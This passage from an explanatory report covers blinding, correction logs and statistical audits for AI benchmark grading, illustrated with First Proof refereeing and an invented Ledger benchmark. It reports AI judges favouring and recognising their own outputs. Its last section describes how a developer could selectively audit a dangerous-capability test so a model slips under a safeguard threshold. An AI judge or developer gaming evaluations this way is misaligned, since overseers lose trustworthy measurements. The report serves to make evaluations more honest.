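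The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Hide Results to Seek the Truth* (*Nature*, 2015) that other sciences should adopt such methods. One option for a study that compares groups is to shuffle the labels. The analyst can then see that one group did better, but not whether that group received the treatment.

Blind analysis also helps when a team finds a fault that its registered plan didn't cover. The team is free to fix it, because it can't see whom the fix will help.

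### Debugging a grader without seeing the scores

Suppose a team is repairing a grader that rejects answers with unusual units. The repair raises model X's score by one point and model Y's by four, which puts Y ahead.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real scores, old grader | 84 | 82 |
| Real scores, repaired grader | 85 | 86 |
| Shown with offsets of +4 and −3, old grader | 88 | 79 |
| Shown with the same offsets, repaired grader | 89 | 83 |
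| Shown with new offsets of +6 and −5, repaired grader | 91 | 81 |

Fixed offsets hide which model leads, but they cancel when the team compares the shown scores from before and after the repair. Someone who knows that X is their own company's model would learn that the repair raises the rival's score by three points more than X's, and might start looking for another bug. Drawing new offsets each time the team sees scores prevents this.

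Showing no totals is simpler, because a programmer doesn't need them to fix a grader. Someone who does no reviewing or repairs can act as custodian. The custodian draws accepted and rejected outputs from every model, removes the model names and shuffles the outputs. Reviewers decide which are correct, and the programmer uses half of these cases to repair the grader and the other half to test the repair. The team then freezes the grader, the custodian runs it on all the stored outputs, and everyone sees the scores at the same time.

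A team blinded to totals may miss a bug, because a strange total is sometimes the first sign of one. Gringras's false gap of 48 points is an example of such a total, but reading the raw responses exposed its cause, and a blind team can do that too. The custodian can also warn the team that some model's results look odd without saying which model or in which direction.

If the team finds a bug after the reveal, it should fix the bug and publish the scores from before and after the fix, as with any departure from a registered plan.

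### What expert reviewers have known

In its review of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI followed part of the order above by having engineers judge each task before they used the automated filter's analysis. This hid the filter's reasons but probably not its verdict, because the engineers received only tasks the filter had flagged. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. The filter may have been accurate, but engineers who expect tasks to be broken may also be more likely to judge them so. Mixing in a few dozen of the 445 unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would have helped separate these explanations.

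OpenAI's *GDPval*, published in 2025, used blinding for its main score rather than for a correction. It covers work products such as legal briefs and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. Professionals in the relevant field compared unlabelled work by AI models and a human expert, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. This hides the source from graders, and those who see only a few comparisons also can't tell the overall results. A competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best, matching or beating the human's work in just under half of the comparisons. That is evidence against favouritism towards OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether graders recognised AI work and marked it up or down. Pairs of human graders agreed about 71% of the time, so graders often disagree even when the source is hidden.

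First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts refereed 39 solutions from four systems in June. The paper and the published summaries of the referees' reports show what the referees knew.

| Information | Did the referees have it? |
|---|---|
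| Which system wrote a solution | No. Each had a random animal name, and only the editors knew the identities |
| That an AI system wrote it | Yes |
| The official solution | At least some did, since one compared a submission with the author's own ideas |
| Other systems' solutions to the same problem | At least some did, and several ranked them |
| Other referees' opinions | Partly. They met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, but had orders to judge for themselves |
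| An earlier grade | No, this was the first grading |

One referee may also have had a personal interest. In a report on Problem 2, a referee complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, and the solution had borrowed its arguments. The solution still passed, so the referees seem not to have let their irritation affect their judgement of the mathematics.

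Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the editors told them to consider whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to check the fix. This is a good rule because it replaces a vague word with a question referees can answer.

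The editors settled disagreements by reading the reports and issuing a single verdict. On one solution to Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions", and the editors chose the latter. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether one solution deserved rejection or major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Neither decision affected whether the solution passed. However, Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that some answers were close to the pass mark.

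The editors knew which system had written what, which could have biased their verdicts. Someone had to keep the list of names, but it could have been a person who issued no verdicts. Abouzaid and colleagues reduce the risk by publishing the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning, so outsiders can check whether each verdict follows from the reports.

Knowing a system's name can affect how graders treat a missing answer. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several AI models, produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The editors gave no verdict, but wrote that a top rating would have been plausible, since ProofCouncil had done at least as well as plain ChatGPT on every other problem. Their guess was reasonable, but a referee who knew the systems only by animal names could not have made it. Howlett gives ProofCouncil's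 result as "six or seven" out of ten. Under the June verdicts it could be at most six, because only seven problems had a passing solution from any system and Problem 6 was one of them. In October, though, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the third batch, two more than in the second. That implies seven in the second batch, a count that must either include the missing answer or rest on a changed verdict.

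For that third batch, about 30 referees again worked without the systems' names. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that correctness ran from −1 to 1, and that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Separate scores let a referee penalize clumsy prose or missing credit without lowering the mark for the mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its solutions had adequate citations.

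### AI models as reviewers

AI models can review far more outputs than people can, and it is easy to control exactly what they see, but they tend to favour their own work. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Composition, Not Conversation* with eleven open-weight models that answered questions about images. Each model also judged all eleven models' answers against a reference answer, for a total of 1.74 million judgements.

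A high mark from a model for its own answers doesn't prove favouritism, because the answers may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Sai Teja and colleagues therefore calculated

self-preference = mark − model's average from all judges − judge's average for all models + overall average

Suppose a model's answers average 50% across all judges, the model awards 60% on average when it is the judge, and the overall average is 55%. Without favouritism, it should give its own answers 50 + 60 − 55 = 55%. If it gives them 58%, its self-preference is three percentage points.

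All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. If the direction were a coin toss for each model, all eleven would favour themselves about once in 2,000 times. The effect ranged from 0.5 points to 12.9 points, with the largest value for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. The formula slightly understates the effect because the averages it subtracts include each model's own mark. The gap between how a model treats itself and how it treats others is about 2.9 points.

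Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias. The judges' instructions contained the question, the reference answer and the conversation, but no field for the name of the model that had answered, so the 2.6 points were measured with the names hidden. Sai Teja and colleagues did not repeat the test with names shown, so we can't tell from this study whether hiding them helped.

A model may favour its own answers here mainly because it misreads the question in the same way when answering and when judging, rather than because it recognises its own style. When the whole question came in one turn, answers averaged only 18 characters, which leaves little room for style. If the model interprets "beside the worker" as "in front of the worker", for example, it will make that error as an answerer and overlook it as a judge, even when the answer's author is disguised.

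Using other judges can counter a model's preference for its own answers. When all eleven judges voted, their majority matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Each model still voted on its own answers, but the other ten could outvote it. Voting also dealt with differences in leniency, which were a bigger problem than self-preference. The most lenient judge accepted 72% of answers and the strictest 40%, a gap about as wide as the one between the best and worst of the eleven models, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model, as it did with Omni-MATH.

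Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. It estimated that a GPT-4 judge favours models from its own family by 0.411 in log-odds. Given two equally good answers, the judge would choose the one from its own family about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Appearing second or being longer than usual each gave an answer a smaller advantage, about four percentage points when the answers were otherwise equal.

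This estimate is less reliable than the eleven-judge result. If the same judge marks every answer, it is hard to tell whether models from its family win because they are better or because the judge favours them. Removing favouritism should also lower those models' scores, yet Katoch and colleagues report that they received the largest upward corrections. The simultaneous adjustments for length and position may explain this, but the discrepancy is a reason to prefer having several judges mark every model.

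A panel also needs rules for failed replies. *One note in three* (2026), a study of mistakes by AI scribes (software that writes up medical appointments), sent 5,898 suspected errors to two AI reviewers from different model families. Both got the same prompt, so differences in wording couldn't explain a disagreement. A failed or unreadable reply counts as a vote that the suspected error isn't real. Such a reply could decide the outcome unnoticed on a panel of three, but with two reviewers it causes a split, and a third model then looks at the evidence.

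An AI reviewer with internet access can also unblind itself. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on proofs from First Proof's second batch, whose referee reports are public. The researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof website and reviewed the list of sites the checkers visited.

### Does style give the author away?

A common objection to blinding is that experienced reviewers will recognise a model from its phrasing or layout. They sometimes will, but a doubtful guess does less damage than a name. Suppose a reviewer adds d points to whichever of two models they believe is their favourite, and guesses correctly with probability q. On average, this changes the favourite's lead by

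d × q − d × (1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

If a reviewer who knows the names adds five points to the lead, one who guesses them correctly 75% of the time adds 2.5 points, and one who guesses them correctly 60% of the time adds one point.

Human reviewers seem to be bad at guessing who wrote an anonymous submission, at least when the author is another person. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun, Apel and colleagues, 2018) reported that 74–90% of reviews at three computer science conferences contained no correct guess of an author. AI models are better at recognising their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries of news articles nearly three-quarters of the time, and that models trained to recognise their own work better also favoured it more.

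Dividing the grading among referees can make it harder for them to recognize which system wrote a solution. First Proof had three referees for each problem, so a referee who stayed with one problem saw at most four solutions, too few to learn a system's habits. All four systems also had to submit LaTeX documents of no more than 12 pages, which removed many differences in format. Some clues remained, such as the "Disclaimer" statements that one system's software had inserted into its outputs.

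**Paraphrasing** goes further by having another model rewrite each output. Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng tested this on AI judges in a 2025 paper, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it came back when they tried to remove the stylistic differences more completely, which again suggests that it depends on more than style. Paraphrasing can also change what reviewers are supposed to judge. First Proof's referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps at length and skipped the hardest one. A rewriting model might fill that gap, or introduce an error into a correct proof. It is safer to standardise the layout and delete self-references, and to paraphrase only texts whose exact wording doesn't matter.

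**Decoys** are cases with a known verdict that reviewers can't distinguish from the rest. They measure how often a reviewer is too lenient or too strict. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used decoys to test AI systems that review scientific papers. The systems reviewed 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two fields. The clean copies also needed adjudication, because a paper may contain mistakes that nobody planted. Three AI judges from different companies decided whether the reviews had caught the planted errors. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and a second look reversed 2.7%. This is good agreement, though three models can all make the same mistake.

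Decoys are only informative if they are as hard as the real cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* left one system's error-filled proofs out of its test set and kept only the remaining proofs on which First Proof's referees agreed, which left 16 of the original 39. The verdicts on those 16 are trustworthy, but a reviewer who judges them well may still struggle with the proofs that divided the experts. The number of decoys also matters, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors in general.

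A team can test for favouritism directly by showing the same output to different reviewers with the right name, a wrong name or no name. Since only the name differs, any change in the acceptance rate is due to the name. This test would also fill the gap in the eleven-judge study.

The easiest way to check a blind is to ask reviewers to guess the source of an output after they rule on it and before they learn any names. A correct guess doesn't always mean that the blind failed. When clinical researchers asked patients which treatment they had received, patients who felt better tended to guess the new drug, so an effective drug could lead to correct guesses even if the blind held. The CONSORT guideline dropped its request for such tests in 2010.

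The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose a strong model gets 80 of 100 outputs accepted and a weak one gets 40 of 100. A reviewer who recognises no style at all, but attributes every accepted output to the strong model and every rejected one to the weak model, will guess right 140 times out of 200, or 70%. The team can detect this by checking the guesses for accepted and rejected outputs separately. Within each group, this reviewer gives the same answer whichever model wrote the output, and so shows no ability to tell the two apart. First Proof's description of its grading doesn't mention a guessing test, so how well the animal names worked is unknown.

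### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" evaluations

In AI, "double-blind" has also come to describe tests in which the model's developer can't see the questions and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes one such pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a secure computing environment.

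| | Google DeepMind's pilot | Blinded grading |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks information | The developer and the evaluator | The people who judge outputs |
| What they can't see | The test questions and the model's weights, respectively | Names, earlier verdicts or scores |
| What it helps to prevent | Training on the test, and theft of the model | Rulings that favour a particular result |

The pilot addresses a serious problem, since developers usually have to rely on contracts to assure others that they haven't used an outside evaluator's questions, and cryptographic evidence is stronger. But the evaluators still know whose model they are testing, and Isaac and colleagues don't describe any blinding of graders. If a grader in such an evaluation rejects a correct answer, the person who rechecks it may know that the answer came from Gemini and how a new ruling would affect Gemini's score.

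## How would a logged correction protocol work from start to finish?

Even with blinding, a team can choose what to recheck and when to stop. A correction protocol settles these choices before the run and records every change afterwards. The protocol proposed below combines parts from survey statistics, medical trials and a few recent AI evaluations, but it has no track record as a whole.

This section uses an invented benchmark, Ledger, which has 2,000 short bookkeeping questions and an AI grader that compares each answer with a reference answer. A developer wants to publish a claim about its new model A. It also tests a rival's model B and its own older model C.

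### What to register before the run

The developer first puts its rules in one file:

| What to register | Entry for Ledger |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A answers at least 65% of the questions correctly, and more of them than model B |
| Model versions | The exact versions of A, B and C, with access dates |
| Harness | The version of the code, full prompts, one attempt per question, no web access; an answer lost to a technical fault gets three retries and then counts as wrong |
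| Grader | The grading model's exact version and full instructions |
| Sampling rule | 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs from each model, drawn at random |
| Review triggers | The sample always goes to review; the team looks for a fault in all the outputs if it explains three or more wrong grades in a sample, or if an outsider reports it with evidence |
| Repair and exclusion | Correct a wrong reference answer, fix a faulty grader, drop a question with two sensible readings |
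| Stopping rule | One audit of fixed size; corrections close 60 days after the run, whatever the scores, and later finds wait for the next edition |
| Scope | Every change applies to A, B and C |
| Unforeseen flaws | A fallback procedure, described below |

Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers should record the version and access date of any model they reach through a provider's service, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, they should record a digital fingerprint of the exact file.

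Before registering anything, the team should debug the harness and the grader on questions that won't count toward the score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. A team with a large benchmark can set aside a far smaller share for debugging and tuning. Ledger's developer uses 100 extra questions for debugging and keeps all 2,000 for the score.

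### What a published hash proves

If the developer doesn't want rivals to read its plan before the run, it can publish a hash of the file instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When the developer releases the plan after the run, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the plan existed in exactly this form when the developer published the hash.

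In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used this method to test reasoning about imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. Each plan contained the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts. Zhang recorded each plan's SHA-256 hash and marked the date in the project's version history, and an automatic check blocked any later edit that didn't match the hash. This prevents silent edits, but the owner of a version history can usually rewrite it, including the dates, so a deposit with an outside registry is better evidence of the date. In *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask for a time-stamped deposit, public or private, before data collection.

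A developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later release only the one that suits the result, so the registry should show how many plans the developer has filed for the same benchmark. Outsiders could also work out a very short plan by hashing every likely version until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

Like any date stamp, a hash can't show that the developer hadn't already run the test. A developer can avoid this problem by registering before the models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried out its protocol on 14 existing models and registered it on 25 March 2026. It also committed to choosing future models only from mid-tier conversational models released by four named companies after that date, excluding "mini" and "lite" variants. Six models later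 qualified. Ledger's developer can't do this for model A, which it has already built, but it could register the same rules for A's successor.

### Estimating accuracy from both kinds of output

The grader accepts 1,320 of model A's 2,000 answers, a raw score of 66%. The team draws 100 of the accepted answers and 100 of the 680 rejected ones, mixes them, and gives them to accountants who see neither the model's name nor the grader's verdict. The accountants find 5 of the 100 accepted answers incorrect and 20 of the 100 rejected answers correct.

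If S is the raw score, u the share of sampled acceptances found wrong and v the share of sampled rejections found right, the estimate of A's true accuracy is

S(1 − u) + (1 − S)v = 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.695

or 69.5%. The first term counts the accepted answers that deserved it, and the second adds the correct answers that the grader missed.

Statisticians have used this approach for decades. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), about an American farm survey that had misclassified some farms as non-farms, credits Tenenbein's work of 1970 and 1972. In Tenenbein's scheme, a cheap but fallible method classifies every case and an accurate one classifies a sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested a similar method on AI models, grouping answers by the model's stated confidence instead of by a grader's verdict. They drew thousands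 of samples from GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions for which they had the full answer key. The estimates centred on the true accuracy of 80.54%, although stated confidence was often a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right. The method needs only random sampling within each group and the correct group sizes.

Correcting only the sampled answers would remove five successes and add 20. This would raise the score only to 66.75%, because the 1,800 unread answers contain the same kinds of mistake. The accountants found 115 correct answers among the 200 they read. Based on those rulings alone, A's accuracy could be anything from 5.75%, if every unread answer is wrong, to 95.75%, if every one is right. The estimate is much more precise only because the team drew the sample at random. A team that picks its own random seed, the number that determines the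 draw, could try several and keep the most flattering sample. To prevent this, Ledger's team takes its seed from a public lottery held after the run.

### How large the sample should be

The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√[S²u(1 − u)/n₁ + (1 − S)²v(1 − v)/n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs reviewed. With 100 of each, it is about 2 points. The table shows other sizes, assuming that the reviewers find mistakes at the same rates.

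| Outputs reviewed from each group | Standard error | 95% interval for A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 points | 61.7–77.3% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 64.0–75.0% |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 65.6–73.4% |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 66.8–72.2% |
| 400 | 1.0 point | 67.6–71.4% |

Halving the error takes four times as much work. The formula slightly overstates the error when reviewers read a large part of the benchmark; for Ledger, the true error with 400 from each group is 0.7 points. With 100 from each group, the interval still includes the raw score of 66%, so the audit suggests that the grader underrates model A but doesn't prove it.

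Even so, the grader's verdicts make the audit much more efficient. If the team had ignored them and drawn 200 outputs from the whole benchmark, the standard error would have been 3.3 points, and the team would have needed about 540 outputs to reduce the error to two points.

The best way to split human rulings between groups depends on each group's size and how mixed it is. In the test by Choi and colleagues, 200 rulings gave a typical error of 4.56 points when split equally among the confidence groups, and 2.46 points when larger groups received more. Some of those groups were tiny, so equal shares wasted effort on them. In Ledger, there are more accepted outputs but the rejected ones are more mixed, so an equal split is close to ideal.

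The formula fails if the reviewers find no mistakes, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Choi and colleagues provide a more cautious bound that holds whatever the reviewers find. For samples of this size, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 10 points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

The standard error also leaves out several other sources of doubt:

- The accountants may be wrong. If they let through 5% of the answers that the grader rightly rejected, the estimate rises by about 1.4 points, and a larger sample won't help.
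- Model A might do better or worse on another run.
- The 2,000 questions may not represent bookkeeping in general. Even if they are a random selection from all such questions, this adds about one point of standard error.
- Model A may have seen some of the questions in training.

### Why each model needs its own sample

There is another way to correct a raw score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the formula

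(S + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the team works out q₁ and q₀ from model A's audit, it gets 69.5% again. The attraction of this formula is that a team could measure the two rates once and reuse them for every model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why sharing the rates q₀ and q₁ between models is risky. The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from MMLU-Pro, it was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, sharing the rates between the two models produced a confident lead for the less accurate one.

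Ledger's team therefore audits model B separately. The grader accepts 67.2% of B's answers. The accountants find that 4% of the accepted answers they sampled were wrong and 9% of the rejected answers they sampled were right, which puts B's estimated accuracy at 67.5%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. B leads by 1.2 points on raw scores, but A leads by 2.0 points on estimated accuracy. The standard error of A's lead is about 2.6 points, so either model could be better. The audit narrowly supports the registered claim that A reaches 65%, but it doesn't establish that A beats B. The developer has to report both results because it registered both claims.

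### A specimen log entry

The grader rejected 20 correct answers in A's sample, nine of them for the same reason. Accountants often write a negative amount in brackets, so "(250)" means −250. The grader deletes brackets before it compares numbers, so it rejects "(250)" when the reference answer is −250 and accepts it when the reference answer is 250. Under the registered rules, nine cases are enough to trigger a wider search. A programmer who can't see the scores repairs the grader, which then re-marks every stored output.

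| Field | Entry 1 |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 May 2026 |
| Version | Ledger 1.0.0 becomes 1.0.1 |
| Trigger | Planned audit: nine wrong grades in one sample with the same cause |
| Reviewers' roles | Two accountants, blind to model and verdict; one programmer, blind to scores |
| Reason | The grader read bracketed amounts as positive |
| Change | The grader now reads them as negative; all questions and reference answers stay the same |
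| Outputs re-marked | All 6,000 |
| Registered rule | Fix a faulty grader |
| Model A | 66.0% to 68.6% (58 answers gained, 6 lost) |
| Model B | 67.2% to 67.7% (12 gained, 2 lost) |
| Model C | 59.0% to 60.1% (31 gained, 9 lost) |

The repair puts A ahead of B by 0.9 points. A reader who distrusts the developer can see that a planned audit found the fault, that all three models had lost some answers to it, and that the fix applied to all three. The reader can also see that A gained the most, because it writes brackets more often.

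### Versions, repairs and older models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers with three parts. The first changes with a major redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Ledger 1.0.1 is therefore a bug fix, the smallest kind of update, yet it changed which model led. A version number identifies the test behind a score, but readers need the log to learn how much a change affected the results.

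A corrected benchmark also needs a new random sample. *SALUS* (2026) describes an audit of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. Researchers reviewed a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development tasks and found errors in 68. After a manual review, BIRD's team changed 21 of these in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 as they were, so at least 23.5% of the sampled tasks were still faulty after the update. Ledger's old sample can't fairly test version 1.0.1, because the team used the mistakes in it to find the fault.

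Ledger's rules drop ambiguous questions because rewriting them is harder than it looks. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* reports a pilot in which a system using GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Seventeen of the revised questions had no writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. The same review recommends keeping both versions of a question and asking blinded judges whether the revision removed the fault without adding another. It also suggests re-evaluating every model.

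Older models make this difficult. Model C's stored answers respond to the old wording, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. If so, the team can compare the three models only on the questions they all answered in the same form. If Model C is still available, it should answer a few dozen unchanged questions along with the new ones. A clear shift in its score on the unchanged questions would suggest that the provider has altered the model or the way it runs.

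The developer then publishes all the figures together: "Model A scored 66.0% on Ledger 1.0.0 and 68.6% on Ledger 1.0.1. Its estimated accuracy, from an audit of 200 answers, is 69.5%, plus or minus 3.9 points. The audit results do not show whether Model A is more accurate than Model B."

### When nobody foresaw the flaw

Suppose the government raises sales tax a week before the run. Sixty Ledger questions ask for tax "at the current rate", and their reference answers use the old rate. Those answers were right when written, and either figure is defensible. The team could change the answers, accept both figures or drop the questions, and the registered rules don't settle which.

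The fallback procedure has four steps:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the scores describes the flaw and lists every defensible remedy.
2. Adjudicators choose one remedy without knowing which models it would help.
3. The team applies it to every model, and publishes the scores under the other remedies too.
4. The log marks the change as a departure from the plan.

The original plan stays unchanged. When Zhang finds a real flaw in a registered criterion, the rule is to create a new version with its own hash, flag the departure in any results that use it, and keep the old version as the reference for earlier runs. If system A beats system B under one correction to the criterion but loses under another, the developer shouldn't claim a lead.

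### What existing practice includes

Three existing approaches cover parts of this protocol: Epoch AI's changelog for version 2 of FrontierMath; STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemicals or pathogens; and the guidance on automated tests from the international network of government evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and usually further conditions for full credit. STREAM and the network's guidance are both voluntary, so "requires" in the table means only that a report can't earn the credit without the required item.

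| Element | Epoch AI's changelog | STREAM | Government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan registered before the run | Omits | Full credit requires saying whether the developer registered how it would interpret the results | Calls it best practice, in the glossary only |
| Exact model version | Omits | Requires | Recommends, with the provider and code version |
| Check on an AI grader | Omits | Requires saying whether there was one | Recommends comparing a representative sample with human judgements |
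| Blinding of human graders | Omits | Requires saying whether they were blinded | Omits |
| Rules for faulty questions | Omits | Full credit requires explaining how the developer handled ambiguous answers | Omits |
| Stopping rule for corrections | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Log of changes | Gives the numbers of problems corrected and removed | Omits | Recommends recording what changed, why, and the effect on results |
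| Old version | Links to it | Omits | Recommends version numbers and keeping full logs |
| Same rules for every model | Omits | Omits | Recommends the same graders and scoring criteria |

Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath online, so readers can still look up what an old score referred to. But the entry for version 2 gives counts for each tier and a link, with no reasons or scores. Its January entry for two Tier 4 problems was closer to the specimen above, because it described each fault and its effect on particular models. Writing 147 such entries would be a lot of work, but a table with a row for each problem and a column for each model would be enough.

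STREAM assesses disclosure, so a developer can earn credit by admitting that its graders weren't blinded. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed. The admission still helps readers judge how far to trust the score. The larger gap is that STREAM assesses a single document at one point in time, so it doesn't cover what a developer should do when someone finds a wrong answer a month later.

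The network's guidance comes closest to the full protocol. It advises evaluators to review a representative sample, which would include both accepted and rejected outputs. However, its advice on recording changes mainly covers refining prompts, settings and scoring rubrics, and its advice to read failed runs in particular could still lead to a one-sided audit.

Few evaluators seem to register anything now. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a pitch for a file format that would hash evaluation plans, says that the preregistration field in Evaluation Cards was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The figure comes from someone promoting a format, but it is plausible because Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, already lets anyone report a wrong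 or missing score by submitting a form with a source, and it keeps versions of its corrections.

### Cost, delay, leaks and scarce experts

If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of 200 outputs, they need about 67 hours per model, or 200 hours for Ledger's three. Much of that time goes into working out the right answer, which is the same for every model, so the team can save time by reviewing many of the same questions for all three. To do this, it gives each question one random number and, for each model, reviews the 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers with the lowest numbers. Each model's sample is still random, but because the samples overlap, the team has to work question by question when it calculates the margin of error on A's lead.

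Replacing the accountants with a second AI model may not save much human work, because people would still have to measure that model's error rates. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human rulings this takes and compared it with a random audit of equal precision. Using an AI judge took fewer human rulings in only six of 56 pairings of judge and tested model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

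Delay is easier to deal with, because writing the plan takes a few hours and the audit can finish after the launch. A developer can publish the raw score on launch day, label it "unaudited" and give a date for the audited score. This is weaker than auditing first, because journalists may never report the second score, but it is better than a silent correction. The promised date also makes it obvious if the developer drops an audit that is going badly.

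Logs can also leak private questions. An entry for a private question can give its code number, the type of fault and the effect on each model's score without quoting the question. The maintainers can publish a hash of the full entry at the same time and release its text when they retire the question. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Maintainers could do the same for log entries.

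For some benchmarks, there are too few experts to review 200 outputs per model. On FrontierMath, where wrong answers almost never match the reference, reviewers can spend most of their time on rejected answers and check only a few accepted ones. On easier material, AI judges can help decide which cases need human review. Zhang had two AI judges from different companies rule on every output. If they disagreed on more than 25% of outputs, a threshold set in advance, a person reviewed every disagreement before the results came out. This saves a lot of expert time, but a person should also check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

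A team choosing a model for its own product doesn't need the full protocol. It can write one dated page stating the claim, the model versions, the grader and the rule that every change applies to every model. It can then review 25 accepted and 25 rejected outputs from each model and keep the log in the same folder as the code. Carro and colleagues allow for private registration and a quick first pass through the planning stages, partly to accommodate small teams. With samples of 25, the standard error in the Ledger example is about four points, which is small enough to expose a badly broken grader. A developer that wants to announce a two-point lead over a rival needs the full protocol and a much larger sample.

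## Who should decide when a developer has a stake in the score?

In the Ledger example, the developer wrote the correction rules, hired the accountants and kept the log. Registration and blinding limit how much the developer can influence the result, but someone still has to decide cases the rules don't settle. The developer will usually prefer one decision, and which one depends on what the score is for.

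### Higher for the launch, lower for the risk report

A developer can gain from a high score on one test and a low score on another. A high score on a coding test helps sell a model, while a high score on a test of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can commit the developer to expensive safeguards or a delayed release.

A developer benefits from rereading only the failures when it is launching a product, and only the passes when it is claiming that a model is safe. In the earlier example, rereading only the passes turned a true accuracy of 70% into 66.5%. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 68% on a dangerous-capability test. If its reviewers check every pass for luck or memorisation but never check whether a failure was unfair, the model in the example would fall below the threshold, and the company would not have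 to add the safeguards.

Wording can have a similar effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. An outside evaluator calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound smaller.

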